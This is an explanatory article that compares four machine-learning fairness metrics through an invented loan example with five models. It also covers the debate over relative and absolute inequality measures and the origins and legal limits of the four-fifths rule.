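# How the choice of fairness metric changes the observed trade-offs: disparate impact, statistical parity difference, average odds difference and the Theil index compared

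## What do the four metrics measure, and what is a trade-off?

A fairness metric is a number that summarises how unequally a decision system treats people, usually people from different groups. Researchers and auditors compute fairness metrics for models that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release before trial. Of the dozens that exist, four recur in machine learning research: the disparate impact ratio, the statistical parity difference, the average odds difference and the Theil index. All four start from a list of yes-or-no decisions about people, and each has one value that stands for perfect fairness. But they measure different things, so a change that brings a model closer to the ideal value of one metric can move it further from the ideal value of another.

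The choice of metric matters because much of this research tries to measure the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Researchers typically train a model, apply a method meant to make it fairer, and report how much accuracy it lost. In their survey of the field, Pessach and Shmueli (2020) call this trade-off inherent. How large it looks depends on the fairness metric, so two careful studies of the same model can disagree about whether making it fairer requires a large loss of accuracy or almost none.

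### Counting right and wrong decisions

A binary classifier is a model that sorts cases into two classes. A bank might use one to approve or reject loan applications. Approval is the favourable outcome, meaning the decision that applicants want. Each applicant also has a true label, which records whether they would repay. The decision and the true label can combine in four ways, and a confusion matrix is a table of how often each combination occurs.

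| | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|
| **Gets the loan** | True positive | False positive |
| **Is refused** | False negative | True negative |

Suppose that 200 people apply for loans, 100 from a privileged group and 100 from an unprivileged group. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) defines a privileged group as one that has historically had a systematic advantage. Real studies usually divide the groups by race, sex or age. In this example, 60 of the privileged applicants and 40 of the unprivileged applicants would repay. A group's base rate is the share of its applicants who would repay, so the two base rates are 60% and 40%.

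The bank's first model, Model 1, lends to 50 of the 60 privileged applicants who would repay and to 10 of the 40 who would not. In the unprivileged group it lends to 30 of the 40 who would repay and to 10 of the 60 who would not. Nearly everything else follows from these counts:

- The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the loan. It is 60% for the privileged group and 40% for the unprivileged group.
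- The true positive rate is the share of those who would repay that gets the loan: 50 out of 60, or 83.3%, against 30 out of 40, or 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of those who would not repay that gets the loan anyway: 10 out of 40, or 25%, against 10 out of 60, or 16.7%.

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the true label. Model 1 makes 80 correct loans and 80 correct refusals, so its accuracy is 160 out of 200, or 80%. Some studies instead use balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, because plain accuracy can be high even when a model always predicts the more common class. In this example the two are equal because half the applicants would repay.

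### Four formulas

Bellamy and colleagues distinguish group fairness, which means that groups receive similar treatment or outcomes, from individual fairness, which means that similar individuals receive similar treatment or outcomes. According to AIF360's *Getting Started*, a group metric calculates a statistic for each group and combines the two values into a single score by taking their difference or ratio. The disparate impact ratio, the statistical parity difference and the average odds difference fit that description, but the Theil index does not.

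The **disparate impact ratio** is the unprivileged group's selection rate divided by the privileged group's. For Model 1, that is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.667. A value of 1 is parity, a value below 1 means the privileged group gets the loan more often, and a value above 1 means the reverse. The name comes from the disparate impact doctrine, the legal rule that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. Pessach and Shmueli describe the ratio as an attempt to express that legal notion mathematically, and many papers judge it against a threshold of 0.8 taken from American employment regulation. Keeping the word "ratio" in the name helps distinguish the metric from the doctrine.

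**Statistical parity difference** is the unprivileged group's rate of favorable outcomes minus the privileged group's, whereas disparate impact is the ratio of the two rates. For rates of 0.40 and 0.60, the difference is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. Parity is 0, and a negative value means that the privileged group does better. Another common name for this metric is demographic parity difference.

Neither calculation uses the true labels, which helps in cases like lending, where a bank normally can't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Analysts can also compute both metrics on historical records before training a model, by using base rates instead of selection rates. Bellamy and colleagues do this for women and men in a well-known set of American census records, where the favourable label is a high income, and get a statistical parity difference of −0.197.

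Pessach and Shmueli point out that a fully accurate classifier can look unfair on disparate impact and statistical parity difference when base rates differ. In the bank example, a perfect model would lend to exactly the 60 privileged and 40 unprivileged applicants who would repay. It would score 0.667 and −0.20, the same as Model 1, which makes 40 mistakes. The metrics can also make an unfair process look fair. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide from another open-source toolkit, Fairlearn, repeats a textbook example of a company that selects applicants from two groups at the same rate, but chooses carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The people selected carelessly will later appear to perform worse.

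The **average odds difference** is the average of two gaps between the groups, one in false positive rates and one in true positive rates, each calculated as unprivileged minus privileged. For Model 1 the gaps are 0.167 − 0.25 = −0.083 and 0.75 − 0.833 = −0.083, so the average is −0.083. Again, 0 is the ideal, and a negative value means that members of the privileged group get loans more often, on average, than members of the other group with the same true label.

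The average odds difference is based on equalized odds, a condition under which the true positive rate and the false positive rate are each the same in both groups. Pessach and Shmueli present equalized odds as a remedy for the weakness of the parity measures, since a fully accurate classifier always satisfies it. But it requires the true labels, and those labels must be reliable. If past discrimination shaped them, equal error rates are weak evidence of fairness. A common related metric, the equal opportunity difference, is the gap in true positive rates alone. Another, the average absolute odds difference, which AIF360 documents next to the signed version, averages the absolute values of the two gaps, so a positive gap and a negative one cannot cancel.

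**Theil index.** This metric comes from the study of income inequality, and an analyst has to give every applicant a sort of income before computing it. The usual score, which the documentation of AIF360 also uses, is the benefit: prediction minus true label plus 1, where a loan and a repayment each count as 1 and their opposites as 0. A correct decision of either kind therefore gives a benefit of 1. An applicant who gets a loan and will not repay it has a benefit of 2, and an applicant who would have repaid and gets nothing has a benefit of 0. The index is then

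T = (1/n) × Σ (b/μ) × ln(b/μ)

where n is the number of people, b is a person's benefit, μ is the average benefit, and the sum runs over everyone. A benefit of 0 adds nothing to the sum, by convention. The Theil index belongs to a family, the generalized entropy indices, in which a parameter alpha sets which part of the distribution counts most; it is the member with alpha equal to 1.

Under Model 1, 160 people have a benefit of 1, 20 have a benefit of 2 and 20 have a benefit of 0, so the average benefit is 1. The 160 correct decisions contribute nothing, because ln(1) is 0. Each of the 20 false positives contributes 2 × ln(2), or 1.386. The total is 27.7, and dividing by 200 people gives 0.139.

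A Theil index of 0 means that everyone has the same benefit, and higher values mean more inequality. The index is never negative and its formula doesn't include groups, so it cannot show which group does better. If an analyst randomly swapped the group membership of all 200 applicants, the result would stay at 0.139. (AIF360 offers a separate between-group version.) Like the average odds difference, the Theil index needs the true labels.

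| Metric | Formula (u = unprivileged, p = privileged) | Ideal value | Privileged group does better when | Needs true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact ratio | selection rate u / selection rate p | 1 | below 1 | No |
| Statistical parity difference | selection rate u − selection rate p | 0 | below 0 | No |
| Average odds difference | ½ × [(false positive rate u − p) + (true positive rate u − p)] | 0 | below 0 | Yes |
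| Theil index | (1/n) × Σ (b/μ) × ln(b/μ) | 0 | (no direction) | Yes |

### Five models for the same applicants

Now suppose the bank has four more models to choose from. The applicants stay the same, and only the decisions differ. The table gives each group's true and false positives, followed by the metrics.

| Model | Privileged: true, false positives | Unprivileged: true, false positives | Disparate impact ratio | Statistical parity difference | Average odds difference | Theil index | Accuracy |
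|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 10 | 30, 10 | 0.667 | −0.20 | −0.083 | 0.139 | 80% |
| 2 | 45, 5 | 34, 16 | 1.00 | 0 | +0.121 | 0.146 | 79% |
| 3 | 48, 8 | 32, 12 | 0.786 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.139 | 80% |
| 4 | 60, 24 | 37, 25 | 0.738 | −0.22 | −0.129 | 0.069 | 74% |
| 5 | 48, 8 | 24, 24 | 0.857 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.198 | 70% |

Which of Models 1 to 4 is the fairest depends on the metric. Model 2 approves loans for 50 people in each group, so its disparate impact ratio and statistical parity difference are perfect. But it has the worst Theil index of the four models, and its average odds difference is well above 0 because unprivileged applicants get loans more often than privileged applicants with the same true label.

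An analyst who chooses by average odds difference would pick Model 3. It has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, but the unprivileged group still gets 12 fewer loans.

Model 4 is a generous lender. It refuses only three people who would have repaid, and its Theil index is half that of Model 1. On every other column except the disparate impact ratio it is the worst of the four. (The ratio puts Model 1 last, although ratio and difference use the same two selection rates.)

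A model can have an average odds difference of 0 and still treat the two groups very differently. Model 5's average odds difference is 0, like Model 3's, but only because its gap in true positive rates (−0.20) and its gap in false positive rates (+0.20) cancel out.

The bank is invented, with counts that make the disagreement easy to see. The disagreement is less clear on real data. Bellamy and colleagues remarked, about one set of their results, that the metrics they plotted, which did not include the Theil index, seemed to move together.

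### Why studies report these four together

The four metrics have separate origins and are discussed together mainly because the same software includes them. That software is AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), an open-source toolkit that IBM researchers released in 2018. Bellamy and colleagues describe more than 70 metrics in the first version, along with nine bias mitigation methods, which change the training data, the training procedure or the predictions to improve a fairness metric. They wanted researchers to be able to compare methods within one framework, and they included so many metrics because they believed no single one is best in every context. IBM moved the project to LF AI in July 2020, and LF AI's project page lists statistical parity difference, average odds difference, disparate impact and the Theil index together as examples of what the toolkit offers.

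AIF360 has become a popular toolkit. It had the most GitHub stars (1,679) of the 13 open-source fairness libraries collected in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025), followed by Fairlearn with 1,230. Once researchers have loaded predictions and labels into AIF360, they can compute each metric with one line of code, and some papers report all of them. *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360* (2023), for example, evaluates a single mitigation method on all four metrics plus the equal opportunity difference.

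Most work uses fewer metrics than that. According to the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), publications on mitigation methods use two fairness metrics on average, and 45% use only one. Readers of a single-metric paper can't tell whether a second metric would have led to a different conclusion. Statistical parity difference was the most common metric, used in 136 publications, while 60 used the disparate impact ratio or one of its variants. The order differs somewhat in software engineering. Of the 95 studies that Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) reviewed in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, 26 used average odds difference or a closely related metric, 25 used statistical parity and 13 used disparate impact.

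The Theil index differs from the other three metrics in how it is used as well as in its formula. Nepomuceno and Petrillo found no settled choice among metrics of individual fairness. Das and colleagues class the Theil index as a mixed metric because it can detect both individual and group unfairness. They examined 60 code repositories that applied fairness libraries to real problems and found no mixed or individual metrics in any of them. So the index appears mostly where researchers run a toolkit's standard set of metrics, and much less where someone had to choose a metric for a live system.

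### The data behind the comparisons

The studies also share datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) traced the datasets used in 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and found Adult in 118 of them, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. These three are among the most common in Nepomuceno and Petrillo's more recent sample as well.

The Adult dataset contains responses to the March 1994 US Current Population Survey, and Bellamy and colleagues use 45,222 of its records. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A high income is the favourable outcome, and the privileged group is either men or white people. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* calls the task contrived and warns that accuracy and fairness on it are very sensitive to the $50,000 threshold.

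The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. It covers defendants whom the tool scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The favourable label is not reoffending within two years, and Bellamy and colleagues treat white defendants and women as the privileged groups. But the labels record new arrests, which depend on where the police are active. The best-known finding about COMPAS, as Pessach and Shmueli summarise it, is that the tool falsely predicted future crime among African Americans at twice the rate for white people. They call this a gap in false positive rates because they count a prediction of crime as positive. If the favourable outcome is counted as positive, as in the bank example, the same mistakes are false negatives.

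German Credit is a small, old dataset of 1,000 people who received loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. It excludes applicants the bank turned down, and its favourable class is the borrowers who repaid on time. A coding error in the popular release makes it impossible to recover the borrowers' sex, yet many studies have used sex as the protected attribute. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* calls such experiments noisy at best.

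These datasets are useful for comparing metrics because their base rates differ between groups, which is when the metrics can diverge most. For the same reason, results from these datasets may overstate how much the metrics would diverge where base rates are close.

### Three different trade-offs

Papers use the word "trade-off" for at least three things, and only two of them bear directly on the choice of metric.

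One trade-off is between fairness and privacy. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) tested whether mitigation methods make it easier for an attacker to work out that a particular person's record was in the training data. Across ten versions of six datasets, plus a synthetic one, they found no inherent conflict. The effect depended on the type of model, the size of the subgroup and the mitigation method. Their tables use familiar metric names for altered formulas. Their "average odds difference" uses absolute gaps, and they rescale disparate impact so that 0 means parity.

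Another is fairness against fairness, where improving one metric worsens another. For statistical parity and equalized odds a few lines of algebra show why. A group's selection rate is a weighted average of its two other rates:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

If a model satisfies equalized odds, the two groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, and only the base rates can make their selection rates differ. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

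statistical parity difference = (base rate u − base rate p) × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For Model 3 this is −0.20 × (0.80 − 0.20) = −0.12, the figure in the table. The product is zero only if the base rates are equal or the true and false positive rates are equal. In the second case, the model is as likely to approve an applicant who would not repay as one who would, so it is useless to the bank. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same conclusion graphically: both conditions can hold together only with balanced base rates or a random classifier. A bank with these applicants and a useful model therefore has to decide which of the two conditions it cares about more.

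In most papers, the trade-off is between fairness and accuracy. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) measures it as accuracy cost, the accuracy of the original model minus its accuracy after the fairness constraint. Compared with Model 1, the original, accuracy is one percentage point lower when selection rates are equal (Model 2) and unchanged when the average odds difference is zero (Model 3). Halving the Theil index lowers accuracy by six points and leaves the bank with a wider gap in selection rates (Model 4).

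## Why can a ratio and a difference of the same selection rates disagree?

The disparate impact ratio and the statistical parity difference compare the same two selection rates, and they always agree on whether a model is at parity and which group does better. But they can disagree about which of two models is further from parity. If the bank replaces Model 1 with Model 4, the ratio improves from 0.667 to 0.738, while the difference worsens from −0.20 to −0.22.

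### How the two are related

Write u for the unprivileged group's selection rate and p for the privileged group's. Since u − p = p × (u/p − 1),

statistical parity difference = privileged selection rate × (disparate impact ratio − 1)

For Model 1 this gives 0.60 × (0.667 − 1) = −0.20. Model 4 lends to 84% of the privileged group and 62% of the unprivileged group, which gives 0.84 × (0.738 − 1) = −0.22. The unprivileged group's relative shortfall is smaller under Model 4, at 26% compared with 33% under Model 1. But 26% of 84 is more than 33% of 60, so the gap between the two groups' lending rates is larger.

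So two models with the same privileged selection rate always rank in the same order on both metrics, as do Models 3 and 5, which both lend to 56 privileged applicants. Of the ten pairs among the bank's five models, only Models 1 and 4 rank in a different order on the two metrics.

Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, worked out the general conditions, using disease rates instead of selection rates. A relative and an absolute measure can move in opposite directions only if both groups' rates rise or both fall. In the bank example, Model 4 makes 24 more loans to the privileged group than Model 1 does, and 22 more to the unprivileged group. It would take 16 extra loans to the unprivileged group to keep the ratio at two thirds, and 24 to keep the difference unchanged. Because 22 is between 16 and 24, the ratio improves and the difference worsens. Both metrics would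 worsen with fewer than 16 extra loans and improve with more than 24.

That range is narrow when the ratio starts close to 1 and wide when it starts far below 1. Moonesinghe and Beckles calculated how often the two measures would move together if both rates rose by random amounts, each up to a doubling. The measures moved together 97% of the time with starting rates of 20% and 19%, but only about half the time with 20% and 0.1%. Real changes to a model are not random, but the measures should still disagree less often for models near parity than for very unequal ones.

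The difference can also improve without helping anyone. Suppose the bank halves its lending to both groups, from 60% and 40% to 30% and 20%. The ratio stays at 0.667, but the difference shrinks from −0.20 to −0.10, even though 20 fewer unprivileged applicants get loans. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* (2013) gives the general rule for health risks that doubling everyone's risk changes absolute measures but not relative ones, and adding the same amount to everyone's risk does the reverse. So when a study plots accuracy against statistical parity difference, some of the apparent gain in fairness may come from approving fewer people, while in a plot that uses the ratio, some may come from approving more.

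### Very low and very high selection rates

The gap is one percentage point in each row of this table.

| Privileged and unprivileged selection rates | Disparate impact ratio | Statistical parity difference | Unprivileged rejection rate / privileged rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 0.50 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| 51% and 50% | 0.98 | −0.01 | 1.02 |
| 99% and 98% | 0.99 | −0.01 | 2.00 |

If an employer interviews 2% of the privileged group and 1% of the unprivileged group, the statistical parity difference is −0.01, close to the ideal of 0, even though unprivileged applicants have half the chance of an interview. If the employer interviewed nobody from the unprivileged group, the difference would still be only −0.02. The ratio shows the inequality much more clearly, although it is also more exposed to sampling error when so few people are selected.

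At high selection rates, the ratio has the same weakness. Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007), in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, calculated the ratio's limits for a population split in half. If 90% of people overall receive a service, the most unequal rates possible are 100% in one half and 80% in the other. So if a bank's applicants come from two groups of equal size and it approves 90% of them overall, its disparate impact ratio cannot be below 0.8, the usual cut-off.

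Houweling and colleagues compared richer and poorer people in 43 low and middle-income countries on child deaths, immunisation and care around birth. Ratios tended to be larger where the outcome was rarer. Differences tended to be small where the outcome was very rare or very common, and largest in between. Comparisons between countries are safer when their overall levels are similar. In both Malawi and Peru, for instance, skilled staff attended about 55% of births, but the gap between rich and poor was 23 percentage points in Malawi and 60 in Peru.

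### Counting rejections instead of approvals

Model 1 rejects 60% of unprivileged applicants and 40% of privileged ones, so the unprivileged rejection rate is 1.5 times the privileged rate. Under Model 4 the rates are 38% and 16%, and the unprivileged rate is 2.375 times the privileged one. Someone who compares approval rates will conclude that Model 4 is the fairer model, and someone who compares rejection rates will conclude that it is much less fair. The statistical parity difference doesn't have this problem. Counting rejections turns −0.20 and −0.22 into +0.20 and +0.22, and the ranking stays the same. (The sign can also flip for a duller reason. Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023), in *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, subtract the unprivileged rate from the privileged one.)

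The two ratios diverge because they divide the same gap by different numbers. If the gap is p − u, then

approval ratio = 1 − gap / privileged approval rate

rejection ratio = 1 + gap / privileged rejection rate

If a bank raises both groups' approval rates by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same. That gap is now a smaller share of the privileged group's approval rate and a larger share of its rejection rate, so the ratio of approval rates moves closer to 1 and the ratio of rejection rates moves further from 1.

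Scanlan (2014) points out in *Race and Mortality Revisited* that whenever one of the ratios and the difference disagree about which of two cases is worse, the other ratio must agree with the difference. The approval ratio, for example, can improve despite a wider gap only if the privileged approval rate rises. The privileged rejection rate then falls, and dividing the wider gap by this smaller number makes the rejection ratio worse. This agreement isn't extra evidence in favor of the difference, since all three numbers come from the same pair of rates. But an analyst who reports a conflict between "the" ratio and the difference has already chosen whether to count approvals or rejections.

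*Methodological Issues in Measuring Health Disparities* (Keppel, Pamuk and colleagues, 2005) shows the same thing in real data on the share of American women aged 40 and over who had had a mammogram in the past two years. Between 1990 and 1998 the share rose among both non-Hispanic white and Hispanic women, and the gap between them barely changed, from 7.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The relative gap in having had a mammogram shrank, with white women 16.6% more likely than Hispanic women to have had one in 1990 and 13.0% more likely in 1998. But the relative gap in not having had one grew, with white women 13.7% less likely to have missed one in 1990 and 19.6% less likely in 1998. The paper recommends counting the adverse event when comparing relative disparities across different health indicators, whereas the disparate impact ratio counts the favourable outcome.

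Relaxing mortgage criteria tends to bring racial groups' approval rates closer together in relative terms but push their rejection rates further apart. Scanlan, a lawyer, argues that American regulators overlooked this when they encouraged lenders to relax their criteria to reduce racial disparities. The regulators kept monitoring rejection rates, so on Scanlan's account, lenders who complied became more likely to be sued for discrimination.

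Machine learning researchers face a similar choice when they code their labels. With COMPAS, some treat a prediction of reoffending as the positive class, and others treat a prediction of not reoffending as the positive class. The statistical parity differences of two such studies would differ only in sign, but converting one study's disparate impact ratio into the other's would require the selection rates.

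### The same dispute in health research

Health researchers have argued about relative and absolute measures for decades because the two can conflict when rates fall in all groups at once, as death rates tend to do. *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (Harper, King and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of prostate cancer deaths among black and white men in the United States. Between 1990 and 2005, the death rate fell by 24 per 100,000 among black men and by 13 among white men. This narrowed the gap from 42.3 to 31.3 deaths per 100,000, but the ratio of the black rate to the white rate rose from 2.18 to 2.38. Studies that used only the ratio concluded that inequality had grown during the 1990s.

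Obesity is closer to the bank's case because the rates were rising. Harper and colleagues report that between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, obesity rose from 13.8% to 24.1% among American men with low levels of education and from 8.6% to 17.1% among those with high levels. The ratio of the two rates fell from 1.60 to 1.41, while the difference grew from 5.2 to 7 percentage points.

Harper and colleagues conclude that choosing a measure involves a value judgement. In their view, an analyst who uses only the ratio implicitly treats equality as all that matters, regardless of overall health. They imagine an intervention that cuts prostate cancer deaths to 2.2 per 100,000 among black men and 1.0 among white men. The ratio would be slightly higher than in 1990, even though very few men would still die of the disease. They argue that using the difference leaves room for other concerns, such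 as how each group is faring.

Asada (2010) replied in *On the choice of absolute or relative inequality measures* that the choice is not about whether equality matters in itself, and that someone who cares only about inequality can use either measure when studying a single population. The arithmetic supports at least part of this reply. A difference of −0.20 could come from selection rates of 60% and 40% or of 90% and 70%, so the difference doesn't reveal the overall level of selection either. Still, Harper and colleagues are right that different kinds of change improve the two measures, and an analyst who picks one takes a position on which kind counts as progress.

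Scanlan rejects the idea that a value judgement could settle the disagreement. He describes four employers who differ only in the cutoff they use for hiring, and assumes that the two groups' qualifications follow bell curves whose averages lie half a standard deviation apart. The employers hire 20%, 40%, 70% and 80% of the advantaged group and 9%, 22.6%, 51% and 63.4% of the disadvantaged group. By the ratio of hiring rates, the first employer looks the most biased and the last the least. By the ratio of rejection rates, the order is reversed. By the difference, the third employer looks the most biased and the first the least. Scanlan thinks it absurd to call any of these employers more biased than another.

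Scanlan instead works backwards from any two rates to the distance between the bell curves that would produce them. For the bank, this distance is about 0.51 standard deviations under Model 1 and 0.69 under Model 4. Lowering Model 1's cutoff until 84% of privileged applicants passed would also let about 69% of unprivileged applicants pass, but only 62% get a loan under Model 4. So by Scanlan's measure, Model 4 is less equal than Model 1, and not just because it approves more applicants.

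This check is useful, but it depends on an assumption about distributions that nobody can observe, as Scanlan acknowledges. It also covers only how biased the employers are, and many people want to know more than that. Even if all four employers are equally biased, the third hires 19 fewer people per 100 applicants from the disadvantaged group than from the advantaged group, while the first hires only 11 fewer. People who care about the consequences of hiring decisions, as well as their causes, have a reason to treat these two employers differently.

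Houweling and colleagues add that the pattern Scanlan describes is only a tendency. Kazakhstan, for example, had fairly low child mortality compared with other countries in their sample, but almost no relative gap between rich and poor. How much the choice of measure mattered also depended on the outcome. Country rankings by ratio and by difference had a correlation of 0.97 for antenatal care but only 0.32 for skilled attendance at birth. *Time trends in ethnic inequalities in child health and nutrition* (2023), a study of 59 countries, got highly comparable results from absolute and relative measures.

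### Choosing between them, or reporting the rates

The case for the ratio is that it describes relative chances. An applicant whose group is selected half as often as another has a real complaint even if selection is rare, and the difference will nearly always look small for scarce goods such as elite jobs. The ratio also lets us compare a process that selects 2% of people with one that selects 40%, if both count the same kind of outcome.

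The difference is better for counting the people affected. Under Model 1, the unprivileged group gets 20 fewer loans per 100 applicants than it would at the privileged group's rate, and under Model 4 it gets 22 fewer. Multiplying the gap by the number of unprivileged applicants gives the total, so a one-point gap among 100,000 applicants means 1,000 fewer approvals. A ratio of 0.5 alone can't give that total. The difference is also useful for decisions that most people pass, because its size is the same whether the analyst counts approvals or rejections.

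Keppel and colleagues recommend measuring disparities in both ways and reading any summary measure alongside the group rates behind it, which also makes sense for classifiers. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a tutorial that uses invented hiring data, reports a difference of 0.12 and a ratio of 0.48 for a model that selects 22.6% of men, 14.9% of women and 10.8% of non-binary applicants. It warns that the difference alone doesn't show which groups are furthest apart or what their selection rates are. With the rates, a reader can calculate either ratio and the difference, and can see whether a gap narrowed because one group gained or because the other lost. Reporting the rates also makes it harder to mislead readers by presenting only the measure that best supports a conclusion, which Kjellsson, Gerdtham and Petrie warn is easy for researchers to do in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements*.

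But people can look at the same rates and still disagree. Harper, King and Young (2013), in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, showed 40 university students graphs of death rates in two populations before and after a fictional health programme. In the scenarios where the gap shrank but the ratio grew, about 60% of the answers were that inequality had decreased and about a third were that it had increased. The students then saw the same graph again with a second one beside it. The share of answers that inequality had increased rose to 70% among students whose second graph showed the ratio, and was 25% among those whose second graph showed the difference. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a headline metric will still shape what readers conclude when the rates are published with it.

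At the bank, Model 4 gives more loans to both groups than Model 1, and the privileged group gains slightly more. Whether that is fairer depends on how much a general increase in lending can make up for a wider gap. It should also depend on who gets the extra loans, which selection rates do not measure. Model 4 makes 46 more loans than Model 1, and 29 of them go to people who will not repay.

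## Where does the 80 per cent threshold come from, and what does it prove?

Many papers call a model fair if its disparate impact ratio is at least 0.8. By that standard the bank's Models 2 and 5 pass, with ratios of 1.00 and 0.857, and Models 1, 3 and 4 fail. The threshold comes from American hiring regulation, where government agencies used it to decide which employers to examine more closely, not whether an employer had broken the law. Courts mostly don't use it to decide that either.

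### A rule of thumb for regulators

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment, but it was unclear whether employers could keep using tests that screened out more black applicants than white ones without being designed to. Federal agencies gave conflicting guidance until 1978, when four of them, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, an employer had to justify a selection procedure only if it had an "adverse impact" on a protected group. The justification usually required an expensive technical study, and without it the agencies would treat the procedure as discriminatory.

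The agencies chose the four-fifths rule as a quick way to spot adverse impact. They would generally take a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact only if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, stress that the agencies made many exceptions to the rule. A smaller gap could count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if few people had applied. An employer that recruited heavily among minorities, or discouraged them from applying, would change its own ratio. The agencies also ruled out using the Guidelines to resolve individual complaints. But employers had a strong incentive to keep their ratios above 0.8 to avoid the cost of a study, and the threshold soon attracted more attention than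 the exceptions.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

A disparate impact case under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, has three steps. First, the plaintiff shows, usually with statistics, that a particular practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a different practice that would meet the employer's needs without the same harm (National Women's Law Center, 2026). Raghavan and Kim note that very few cases succeed at this last step.

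The disparate impact ratio is relevant only to the first step. Suppose the same steps applied to the bank, and a rejected applicant challenged Model 1. The ratio of 0.667 would help to show that the model turns away more unprivileged applicants. The bank would then have to show that the model predicts repayment, which requires the true labels, and the ratio does not use them. If the bank did so, the applicant could point to Model 3, which is just as accurate and has a ratio of 0.786. That is also below 0.8, but this step compares Model 3 with Model 1 rather than with the threshold. Model 2 would be harder to judge. Its ratio is 1.00, but its accuracy is one percentage point lower, and someone would have to decide whether it still met the bank's needs.

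Even at the first step, courts do not treat 0.8 as the test. In 1988 the Supreme Court called the four-fifths rule no more than a rule of thumb, and federal appeals courts have taken the same view. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), nearly all officers of every race passed a police drug test, so the ratio of pass rates was close to 1. The appeals court still found enough evidence of a disparity to move on to the city's justification. In other cases, judges have found a ratio below 0.8 unconvincing because the samples were small.

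### Why courts look at statistical significance

Raghavan and Kim imagine two firms, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with 10. Each hires 30% of the men and 20% of the women, a ratio of 0.67. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the four-fifths rule for disadvantaging men. The rule depends only on the ratio of the hiring rates and doesn't account for how easily chance could have produced the gap.

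Courts therefore use tests such as the chi-squared test, often with a cutoff of 5%. Even the larger firm's gap isn't significant by this standard, because a gap at least that wide would turn up about 10% of the time if men and women had the same chance of being hired. The bank's Model 3 fails the four-fifths rule, but its gap isn't significant either. The chi-squared test gives a probability of about 9%, and one more loan to an unprivileged applicant would raise the model's ratio to 0.804. For Model 1 the probability is about 0.5%, so chance is a much less plausible explanation.

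Significance tests can miss real discrimination in a small dataset, and in a very large one they find almost any gap significant, however trivial. Courts also consider the size of the gap, and they have to decide whom to compare. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the example of firefighters serving Brooklyn, whom an analyst could compare with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. No formula determines which population to use, and the choice can change the result.

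The four-fifths rule is also stricter for selective employers because it uses a ratio. In another of Raghavan and Kim's examples, an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of black applicants fails, while one that hires 90% and 73% passes.

### From guideline to software

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues turned the rule into a computer science definition in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015). Under it, a dataset has disparate impact if the minority group's rate of positive outcomes, divided by the majority group's, is 0.8 or less. They also proposed a test to run before training a model, which checks whether an algorithm can predict people's group from their other attributes. If it can't, a model trained on those attributes can't treat the groups very differently. If it can, their method alters the attributes until they no longer reveal the group.

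The definition spread because it was easy to program. AIF360 includes both the ratio and the repair method. Raghavan and Kim add that vendors of lending, housing and hiring software sometimes cite the four-fifths rule as a measure of legal compliance, and that some toolkits refer to it regardless of what the model is used for.

Watkins and colleagues describe what the agencies' rule lost when it was turned into the new definition. The agencies had said that a low ratio would "generally" count as evidence of disparate impact, but the new definition treats a low ratio as disparate impact itself. It also extends the rule from hiring to any yes-or-no decision, and from race, sex and ethnicity to any attribute with two values. With only two values, an analyst may have to combine several ethnic groups into one, which can hide the group with the lowest selection rate.

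The comparison group also changed. The Guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, while Feldman and colleagues always divide by the majority's rate. Suppose a model selects 50% of the privileged group and 65% of the unprivileged group. The disparate impact ratio is 1.3, so a program that only checks for values below 0.8 would not flag it. Under the Guidelines, the privileged group's rate is 77% of the highest rate, which is evidence of adverse impact.

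Watkins and colleagues also object to the name "disparate impact". It can now mean a body of law, a court's finding or a number, and people who calculate the number may think they have established the finding. This is a good reason not to call a model legally compliant because its ratio is 0.81, but a weaker reason not to use the ratio to describe selection rates, as long as nobody gives it legal meaning.

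### When developers aim for the threshold

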